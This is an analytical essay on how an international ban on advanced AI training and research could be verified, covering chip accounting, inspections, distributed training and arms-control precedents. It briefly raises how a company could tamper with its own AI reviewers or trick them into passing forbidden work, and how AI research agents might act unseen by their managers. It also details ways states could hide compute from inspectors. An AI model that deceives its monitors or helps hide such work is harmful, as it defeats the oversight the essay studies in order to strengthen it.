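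Inspectors could never read all the records themselves, so AI Frontiers would let them use AI, either the company's own agents or outside systems that the inspectors trust. The outside systems are better, because a dishonest company could tamper with its own agents. Even then, Scher points out, inspectors would have to make sure that no required review was skipped and that nobody could trick the reviewing AI into passing forbidden work. With automated review, inspectors would not have to see everyone's messages, because the software could report only suspected violations. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* is sceptical of relying on small teams of government auditors, because it expects cheaters to find them much easier to outwit than the general public. It recommends publishing almost all AI research.

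### Are the secrets already lost, and can inspectors find hidden projects?

Foreign inspectors with this much access would learn a company's trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that states can steal them anyway, because employees change jobs, discuss breakthroughs on internal chat and are open to bribery or coercion. Some evidence supports this. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report in which a former OpenAI researcher recounted two security weaknesses, one of which had been reported on the company's chat system and left unaddressed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute described growing Chinese distillation of American models, which means training a model on another model's answers.

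Distillation is weak evidence that research secrets leak, though, because it copies some of what a model can do but reveals little about how its developers trained it. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* also very roughly estimates how much progress in algorithms would leak under different rules: about 67% if companies published nearly everything, about 47% if researchers and auditors worked behind a security barrier and released edited reports, and about 14% if they stayed inside and sent out almost nothing. If these guesses are anywhere near right, secrecy does help protect research, and letting in a rival's inspectors would do real harm. Under a ban, that harm should shrink over time because the companies would not be producing new secrets of this kind.

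Inspectors inside declared companies cannot see projects hidden elsewhere. To find these, AI Frontiers proposes making the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, subtracting the chips at declared sites, and checking the remainder against satellite images and electricity use. This could reveal a large hidden data centre, but it would not find eight chips in an office, and eight chips were enough for about half of the improvements in Barnett's study. Larger projects might also escape detection. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. Scher names secret data centres as the hardest problem in verifying a research ban.

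Classified sites are another gap. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objected that inspectors would not get into them, because national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. A defender of the proposal answered that chip accounts would show whether such sites held enough chips to matter, and that refusing to reveal what the sites were doing would itself justify sabotage. The defender is in effect arguing for threatening states that refuse inspection, and conceding that whole-lab inspection cannot verify what happens at a site the host keeps closed.

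### When AI agents do the research

If the leading companies succeed in automating AI research, people will become less useful as witnesses. A secret project has so far needed both expert researchers and compute, but Scher points out that with sufficiently capable AI it would need only the compute. A manager of hundreds of AI agents might honestly tell an interviewer that nothing new had come up, without knowing what the agents had tried that week.

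Fewer people would also be able to blow the whistle. Suppose everyone who knows about a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is about 87% if 100 people know, but about 10% if only five do.

On the other hand, AI agents can leave a fuller record than people do. A company can store their instructions, their code and much of their written reasoning, and Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees. Automation might therefore make whole-lab inspection more informative in a declared laboratory, if inspectors could trust the logs. At an undeclared site, they would have no logs and few witnesses.

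Scher also considers restricting monitored chips to approved models that cannot do forbidden research. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and an approved list would not stop a capable model from running on chips that inspectors had not found. These limits are a good reason to agree on a ban before models that can do the research have spread.

### The cost to researchers' freedom

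These measures would place a heavy burden on researchers. Foreign officials could question them about their work and read what they type, and their own government would keep track of their jobs. They might need permission to publish. Scher's list also includes making high-risk researchers work in secure rooms without their own phones. Most of these people would have done nothing wrong, and the restrictions could last for much of their careers. A government could also use the same powers against its critics, or to suppress research it disliked for other reasons. Scher names political repression and excessive surveillance as major risks if governments adopt these methods without proper safeguards.

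Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. This argument will persuade only readers who expect such a system fairly soon.

A better argument for monitoring researchers is that it could avoid the need to monitor home computers. If research continued, people could train dangerous AI with less and less hardware, until ordinary consumer machines were enough. Governments would then have to monitor everyone's computers or give up on the ban. Monitoring some tens of thousands of specialists would be less intrusive.

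They also point out that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research, and they propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. But the nuclear precedent is legally uncertain in the United States, where the law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Shared control also offers little reassurance, because one of the two governments in charge would be China's, which is unlikely to defend a researcher's right to speak freely.

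*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* rejects any surveillance of researchers. It accepts that secret projects would obtain all the algorithms, and relies on slow algorithmic progress and on keeping those projects short of chips. Even this milder approach has met objections about state power. Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government, wrote that under Plan A "a cadre of elites decides which research directions are permissible". In *Our Response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the plan's defenders call much of the criticism misleading. One of them concedes in the discussion below it that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to do it badly.

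States could use only the less intrusive methods. Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers require no surveillance, and software that reports only suspected violations would protect most people's privacy. Verification would then depend heavily on insiders willing to come forward, who would face the greatest risk in the countries that are hardest to monitor from outside.

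## Finding projects that were never declared

In nuclear safeguards, a state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Meters, seals and repeated calculations at known data centres mostly test correctness. A state could pass all of these tests and still train a banned model at a site it had not declared.

Showing that a host's declaration is complete is harder than showing that it is correct. To check correctness, inspectors pick items at random from the host's list and calculate how likely they are to miss a false entry. They have no list of undeclared sites to sample, so they would have to search the whole country. If they found nothing, either there was no site or they had looked in the wrong places.

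Nuclear inspectors can get around part of this problem by tracking uranium and plutonium. AI inspectors could track chips in the same way, since every cluster needs them and few factories can make them. If inspectors know how many chips exist and can find nearly all of them, the number missing sets an upper limit on the size of all secret projects combined, wherever they are.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of what AI agreements could learn from nuclear ones, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps once governments want to. This is especially good advice for chips, because a register opened today would cover new chips even though it would miss many older ones.

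### Counting chips

The calculation is simple:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips found at declared sites

New chips are the easier part to track because so few companies make them. MIRI, in a 2026 reply to the objection that countries would cheat, points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. MIRI would put cameras in the factories, count components at several stages of production and check that defective parts are really scrapped. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, suggests starting with the memory, the processors, and the packaging, testing and assembly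 that follow. Counting at several stages helps because anyone who hid finished chips would also have to account for the missing memory. If all this worked, inspectors could notice the loss of even a few chips.

China's own factories are the main gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. American inspectors could not check even this small output from Nvidia's or TSMC's records, so they would need access to the Chinese factories.

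Chips that companies sold before the ban are harder to find. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, proposes that each government require owners to report clusters above 16 H100s. The government would also examine distributors' sales and financial records, interview technicians who build data centres, and send in the police if it suspected concealment. International inspectors would oversee the search. These powers would work well against a company that hid chips from its government but badly if the government itself had hidden them, and the commentary lists secret projects with undeclared chips as a significant challenge.

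Small errors in the records matter because the totals are large. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of one family of chips, the TPUs that Broadcom supplies, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. A 1% error in that figure would be 20,000 H100-equivalents.

A state could also hide chips by reporting them as destroyed. Chips wear out, and MIRI knows of no good estimate of how quickly, so a state that had hidden 50,000 chips could claim they had burnt out. Inspectors should subtract chips from the number a state must account for only if they have seen the remains.

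Customs and financial data can expose large movements of chips that sales records miss. The record of American export controls shows that such data can reveal a lot, but late. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the number of chips reportedly smuggled in 2024 in the tens to hundreds of thousands. In September 2026, Epoch AI found trade data consistent with smugglers having sent more than $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That would buy nearly 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, about $500,000 for 16. Analysts could therefore see signs of smuggling on this scale, but they can't tell from trade figures which buildings the chips ended up in. A purchase of only 16 chips would be too small to show up in those figures at all.

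### Looking for the sites themselves

A secret cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would draw about 10 megawatts, at roughly a kilowatt per chip. The electricity company would certainly notice, but a foreign inspector might not if the state supplied the figures. The state could also hide the power use by putting the cluster beside a steelworks or on a military base, where heavy use is normal, or by running it on generators.

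The largest sites are the easiest to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) says that frontier-scale data centres are impossible to hide because they are so large and use so much power, and the treaty commentary predicts that governments will locate large ones within days or weeks. Private analysts already do some of this work without inspection powers. Epoch AI, for example, has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, which is in Tennessee.

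Intelligence agencies and defectors could reveal a cluster of any size, but nobody can count on them to do so. A challenge inspection could also confirm a cluster of any size, but only after someone has identified a suspected site, which makes it a poor way to search a whole country.

The sizes below are rough illustrations, worked out from the prices and power figures above.

| Evidence | Smallest cluster it might reveal | How a state could avoid it |
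|---|---|---|
| Factory records of new chips | A few chips, if inspectors track each one | Secret production, false reports of scrap |
| Sales records of older chips | Thousands | Resellers, smugglers, purchases before the ban |
| Customs and financial data | Thousands, but without a location | Many small purchases |
| Electricity data | About 10,000 | Generators, sites next to heavy industry |
| Satellite images | Tens of thousands in a new building | Old or underground buildings |
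| Intelligence and defectors | Any size, with luck | A small, loyal team |
| Challenge inspection | Any size, at a named place | Delay, refusal, moving the chips |

### How many chips would a secret run need?

An H100 can run about twice as fast in an 8-bit number format as at the precision the MIRI draft uses for counting. Developers can train in that format, and a cheater presumably would. Each chip would do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second at half its top speed in that format.

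Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip would perform 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in that time, and about 130 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴. They would cost about $4 million and draw about as much power as a hundred American homes. Most of the methods in the table would miss them. The 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would take about two years to do the same work.

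Chip accounting cannot verify the limit itself, because no country could show that it had accounted for all but 130 of its chips.

But a project that breaks the limit may still be far from building something dangerous. The limit is deliberately low, and companies passed it years ago. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 66 times the limit. GPT-5 was not a superintelligence. A secret run of that size would need about 8,500 chips for 90 days. Nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model would take, but if it took 10²⁷, for illustration, it would need about 130,000 chips and 130 megawatts over the same period. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a single site that big.

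### How quickly the numbers shrink

The draft estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. If that rate held, this picture would change within a few years. The table shows how many H100s a 90-day run would then need to produce a model of the same ability.

| Compute needed today | Chips today | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
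| 10²⁴ (the draft's limit) | 130 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (GPT-5) | 8,500 | 940 | 105 | 12 |
| 10²⁷ (illustration of a dangerous run) | 130,000 | 14,000 | 1,600 | 180 |

In just under two years, the 16 unmonitored chips could do in 90 days what now takes 10²⁴ operations. The wait would be three years if the number of operations required only halved each year, or 11 months if it fell tenfold each year.

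The true rate under a ban could be much higher or lower than the draft's estimate, which describes a period when thousands of researchers were free to work on better methods and often published them. A ban on that research should slow progress, but AI that can do research would speed it up in any project that continued in secret. The gains might also be smaller for small clusters. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, many improvements that greatly reduce the compute needed for a frontier run would help little on 16 chips, and the table's right-hand columns are too pessimistic.

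Another commenter there is more worried about a sudden discovery. Researchers might find a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. The commenter wants penalties for spreading such knowledge, and wants Chinese researchers constantly present in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese ones. A reply pointed out that both governments would then learn of the discovery, and each could use it secretly on hardware too small for the other to find. Verification would then have failed, and the ban would survive only if both governments were afraid to run the algorithm.

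The price of running models has fallen much faster than threefold a year. By widely reported estimates, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops roughly tenfold a year or more. That number does not belong in the table because it measures what users pay for answers, which can fall because chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. It can even fall because training has become more expensive, since developers can train a small model for longer so that it costs less to run. The falling price still matters because, if a secret project used existing models as its researchers, the same hidden chips could do more research each year.

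### Training across many small sites

A secret project can spread its chips across several sites. Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, but a family of methods called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before communicating with the others. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, average them and continue training. According to Rahman, who works at MIRI, this could reduce the bandwidth each site needs to less than 100 megabits a second, about the speed of home internet. Data centres commonly use connections at least 4,000 times faster.

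Rahman built a simulator to find out what a well-funded developer could do in up to two years with sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents, the size that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. The last column of the table below gives the size of a well-planned run at one site that would produce an equally good model.

| Size of the run, after losses from slow links | Small sites | Hardware cost | Equally good run at one site |
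|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (GPT-5) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A developer could break the draft's limit with two small sites, neither of which would have to register. But returns diminish steeply as sites are added. Going from 101 sites to 4,706 costs about 42 times as much and yields only 2.7 times as much effective compute. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and a small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a small one on far more data than it can use well.

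The figures come from a simulation that extends published experiments to larger scales. Rahman mostly assumed that the methods would get worse with scale, which may be too pessimistic. When developers trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, over the internet, they compressed the exchanged data 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, about nine times more than the simulator's original assumption.

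To make this kind of evasion harder, Rahman would require owners to register clusters by memory as well as speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips count as only about 16 H100-equivalents because they are slower, but together they have enough memory to train a model with 250 billion weights. Rahman also recommends tracking chips, tracing payments and rewarding whistleblowers, because inspectors could not detect such small sites by their heat or electricity use. Even if inspectors found one, they might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger training run.

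The 16-chip limit mainly restrains private developers who want to stay within the letter of the registration rules. A government running a secret project has already decided to break them, so it could use larger sites, which Rahman finds much more efficient. For example, 50 sites with 1,000 chips each would draw about a megawatt apiece, too little for most of the searches described above to detect. Together they could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations a year, before any losses from slow connections. Distributed training therefore weakens the most reassuring argument for verification, that a dangerous project would need a data centre too big to hide. But the project would still need at least as many chips, so counting chips becomes more important than looking for buildings.

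### Would a large secret project be caught?

MIRI thinks verification would probably work because states could find the vast majority of existing chips and almost all new ones, and any they missed would wear out and not be replaced. Owners would also have less reason to hide their chips because the draft agreement lets them keep running today's models on monitored hardware. MIRI admits that methods for verifying the limits on research are less developed, but considers a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than any physical one.

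The post's author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape, but stresses that nobody knows. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations a year, nearly five times what GPT-5 took. With 500,000 chips, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁸, or about 240 times GPT-5. MIRI expects the leakage to be low enough not to be a major concern, though it calls this hard to predict. That seems reasonable at the low end of the estimate. At the high end, a state would have more than enough hidden hardware for the illustrative 10²⁷-operation run above, even if it wasted nine-tenths of the capacity.

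Other states would also know little about what such a project had achieved. A MIRI author discusses having the international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a cheater might have, but has mixed feelings about this because it would mean continuing the work that the ban is meant to stop.

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, takes a different approach in Plan A, the US–Chinese slowdown that it published in July 2026. It calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a detailed guide to the scenario, describes a count of AI chips that would start with declarations from companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, the count would cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, which is about 2,800 H100-equivalents in the scenario. About 1% of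 sales would remain untraced. Analysts would find half of that with satellite images, and the governments would offer cash and amnesty to anyone who came forward with the rest.

The plan's figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so even 0.5% is 1.4 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports a less optimistic estimate that the two governments could track 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 4.2 million missing. That number of chips is well above MIRI's guess, mainly because Plan A starts later and lets the world keep building data centres.

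Alexander nevertheless reports that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate does not carry over directly to a ban. Under Plan A, the project would have to overtake AI that keeps improving, using a tiny fraction of the compute, whereas a ban would stop the leading AI from improving. But a secret project under a ban would have to make its own discoveries, while Plan A would publish almost all research, including whatever the project needed. A participant in the discussion of the plan prefers to restrict the supply of chips heavily and guesses that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A smaller supply would also make any given percentage of missing chips less dangerous.

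The scenario includes a version of a ban, called Plan S, that covers 99% of the world's AI compute and all advanced chip factories by the end of 2030. Secret projects still appear everywhere, but research goes at least ten times more slowly because computer scientists come to regard it as taboo. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A, but expects that even a well-run shutdown could collapse within about a decade. Alexander says that under either plan, rivals can no longer verify an agreement once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

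Much of the necessary equipment does not exist yet. In a follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, one of the plan's contributors asks for more work on devices that would restrict a data centre to running existing models, some of which is in progress. The contributor also hopes for "silver bullet" technologies, such as AI that could audit private records without revealing them, and reliable lie detectors. These two would help most with checking that no project was left undeclared, because they could expose a secret project without anyone having to find its chips. Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring declared sites to take one or two years.

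The sharpest criticism of the plan is Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman notes that the project itself rates core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, yet its scenario goes from prototypes to a nearly complete count of the world's compute in about three years. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to open their industries, and would want something in return. Friedman also cites the project's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

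Friedman's most important objection here is that the system would still need trust, because every later count would build on each side's baseline declaration, its first account of what it owns. The objection is only partly right, because when an American company sells chips to a Chinese one, both countries have records of the sale, and neither government can easily change the total alone. Trust is unavoidable when the maker and the buyer are in the same country, because their government could alter both sets of books before inspectors arrived. This applies to Nvidia's sales to American companies, though TSMC's records in Taiwan would offer some check on those, and to Huawei's sales within China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed.

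## Why states limit what inspectors may see

A government that is complying with the ban may still have good reasons to refuse inspectors access. Almost every check works better with more access, but inspectors who trace a data centre's power cables also learn where they could be cut, and inspectors who read a company's code to look for forbidden research also learn how the company builds its models.

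### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse to let inspectors go everywhere because what inspectors learn could help the other side win a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. They use it to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, even though arms races are expensive and limits could usually leave both sides better off. Most people assume that such agreements fail because each side fears secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by giving inspectors full access.

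One mathematical model of arms agreements has two states, a host that might arm and a rival that watches it. The host must be open enough that the rival is likely to detect cheating, so that the host gains nothing by trying. But if the host is too open, the rival may learn so much that it would do better to attack or race ahead than to keep its word. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the host can safely allow, no level of openness will work.

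For example, suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 100 to the two states together. If inspectors learned nothing useful, the rival could get 40 by breaking the agreement, and the host could get 45 by expelling the inspectors and arming. Those figures total 85, so the states can divide the 100 in a way that gives each more than it would get by breaking the agreement. If the inspectors' discoveries raise the rival's figure to 60, the total rises to 105, and however the states divide the 100, at least one of them would gain by breaking the agreement.

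In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if monitoring could be made almost perfect and inspections revealed nothing except whether the host was complying. That would be true no matter how fast a cheater could arm or how slowly the other could respond, because the rival would learn of the cheating at once and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This suggests that leakage is a more basic obstacle to a ban than the speed of a breakout. But nobody knows how to monitor small undeclared sites that well.

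Inspections can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want other countries to know. A country with fewer working chips than its rivals think would have a similar reason to oppose inspections. The great powers then managed to limit large warships, but only because spies could watch the shipyards, so no country had to let inspectors in.

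### Where AI data centres fall

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties of a technology largely determine how severe the trade-off is. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses or, under a ban, forbidden from permitted activity. If they look alike, inspectors need to see more. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When use is widespread, inspectors will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies by these properties and looked at what states had agreed on.

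| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements come most easily | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the technologies for which they consider the problems of arms control insurmountable. They suggest that states regulate what others do with such technologies instead of who may have them. Regulating use would be useless against superintelligence if its first harmful act could leave no one able to respond.

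Their prediction is about military AI in general, where software may be the only difference between a weapon and a civilian product. Large data centres are easier to monitor from outside, but inside them a host can disguise forbidden training as permitted inference. They therefore fall somewhere in the middle on the first property, how easily forbidden uses can be told apart from permitted ones. They are close to the worst case on the second, how closely military and civilian uses are mixed, because a single cluster may run a chatbot, search for new medicines and analyse intercepted messages.

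States can change how closely their military and civilian technology resemble each other and whether the two share sites. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union launched its spacecraft and its missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, the space rockets looked different, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Governments could similarly move military and intelligence computing out of the data centres that inspectors visit. They would then have to find another way to show that the military sites were not training banned models.

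### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The talks failed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

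Mark Daley, a Canadian professor who studies AI and strategy, opens his article *Proving the Negative* (August 2026) with this episode. He points out that neither number came from seismology. Each government had decided how much doubt it could accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, so agreeing on five would not necessarily have saved the ban.

If one of 100 unexplained tremors in a year were a secret test, inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 3% chance of reaching the test site with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. Inspectors would have chosen better than that, but most of the doubt would have remained with either number of visits.

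Inspectors would find an AI ban even harder to verify than a nuclear test ban, because a training run produces no worldwide signal like the tremor that shows roughly where to look for an underground test. A yearly quota of visits would be of little use unless intelligence or chip records had already identified suspicious sites.

### Counting missiles without seeing inside them

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the banned missiles travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile-related sites "anytime anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would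 have let Soviet inspectors near stealth technology and radar. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA even recommended having no inspections.

The treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, succeeded by limiting inspectors to a much narrower question. At a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, they only had to determine whether vehicles leaving the gate carried banned missiles. The factory also made a permitted missile, so the Americans devised a sensor that could distinguish the two types without revealing the permitted missile's design. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Each side could also carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year at other sites, a quota that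 later fell to 15 and then 10.

Soviet leaders had also come to see inspections as less risky. They believed that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so openness would embarrass the armed forces without weakening the country. A government might likewise find that some of the secrets its AI companies call vital would be of little use to a rival.

The START treaties limited longer-range weapons. The 1991 treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked that a missile carried no more than that. New START, signed in 2010, counted the actual warheads and gave each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the host showed them the missile's front section with the warheads under covers. They could count the covered objects without learning what a warhead looked like. The two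 countries had carried out 328 inspections under New START by 2020, when the pandemic stopped them. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

AI inspectors could count covered servers in much the same way, but they could not tell how many operations a server had performed by looking at it. Banned missiles differed physically from permitted ones, whereas a forbidden training run may differ from a permitted one only in how long it lasts. The closest equivalent to the Votkinsk sensor is a power meter, but a host can disguise training so that the meter's readings don't reveal it. Inspectors also couldn't rely on guarding a gate, because a host can send a finished model out over a network.

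### The inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent for AI because it covers private companies with valuable trade secrets. The chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections during the negotiations. Members must declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and international inspectors check both. By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes.

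The convention allows any member to demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the host has no right to refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. These rules are much stronger than those in the MIRI draft, under which the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

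No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The accuser would have to name a country publicly and might have to reveal how it became suspicious. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish, even if the accused had cheated and hidden it successfully. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not use the procedure against a violator protected by a great power. Syria, which had Russia's support, is an example. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites in April 2018 after a chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

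A ban on AI would have the same problem, but worse, because the states most likely to be accused are themselves great powers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose letting the monitoring system start an inspection automatically when it detects unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make an accusation. This is a good idea for declared sites with meters. But an undeclared site would have no meter to trigger an inspection, so somebody would still have to accuse the host.

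The timing of inspections would also have to change. Under the chemical convention, a host can learn of an inspection 12 hours before the team reaches the country, then keep the team outside the suspected site for up to 108 more hours, five days in total. Chemicals leave traces that are hard to remove in that time. A data centre's operator can delete a model in minutes, although they would struggle to move 10,000 chips in five days without anyone noticing.

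### Managed access

The chemical convention also contains the best-known compromise between openness and secrecy, called managed access. The host may shield some items as long as it still shows whether it is complying. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. It can also limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. If it keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve their suspicion another way.

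A host might refuse to let inspectors into one room of a data centre because an intelligence agency uses it. The inspectors could instead put a meter on the room's only power cable. If the room draws 100 kilowatts, it holds roughly 100 H100s, which at half speed would need nearly eight months to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The meter would therefore rule out a large violation within a few months while revealing very little about the agency's work. But the same chips could break the draft's post-training rule in 23 days. The method would also hardly help at a classified site with 10,000 chips, which could reach the 10²⁴ limit in a little over two days.

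Negotiators might have to accept such gaps. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this arrangement, arguing that inspections of the bases could have given the United States a list of targets and that an imperfect agreement can still be good enough. The arrangement is easier to defend for uranium than for AI, because a bomb program needs material from plants that inspectors can watch, while a military data centre with enough chips needs nothing more from civilian ones.

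Another remedy is a neutral inspectorate that sees everything and reports only whether the host has complied. Both sides have to trust it, and spies can infiltrate it, as American intelligence reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Staff could also take secrets with them when they leave. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The chemical inspectorate makes its staff leave after seven years. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would regularly lose staff who had seen several companies' secrets and whom rival companies would want to hire.

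Daley wants the limits built into the equipment so that the host need not trust the inspectors to behave well. The host should be able to check what the equipment collected, what the inspectors kept and what they passed on. Daley calls this property filterability. Before anyone installed a monitoring device, a technical body would specify everything the device could reveal beyond compliance. The body would then test how much more a rival could learn by asking many questions or by combining the answers with other data. Each yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit, but thousands of answers about well-chosen records could describe much of a site's work.

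Cankaya's sealed facility for repeating a host's calculations already partly does this. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could protect its secrets from a determined state. Such a system also couldn't limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

### Why better analysis does not settle the matter

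Daley gives three warnings from the history of arms control. The observations that prove compliance also tend to reveal military secrets. Better analysis helps inspectors spy as well as detect violations. Finally, governments decide how much proof is enough, so better instruments cannot settle disputes over whether the proof is sufficient.

The second warning is especially relevant because inspectors would use AI to read the data. Suppose a site reports only its daily electricity use and how many chips are out of service. An AI system could compare these figures with satellite images, job advertisements, scientific papers and shipments of parts. It might detect a secret training run, but it might also work out how often the laboratory runs experiments, how reliable the country's chips are and how much computing power the government could mobilise in a crisis. The host must also consider what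 better systems could learn from the same records in ten years.

These problems can reinforce each other. A host that fears such inferences hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, and meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more afraid. Opponents of a nuclear test ban used doubt in a similar way. They pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but its success depended on the rock, the construction and any other signs the cheater left behind. The opponents assumed conditions that favoured the cheater and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban.

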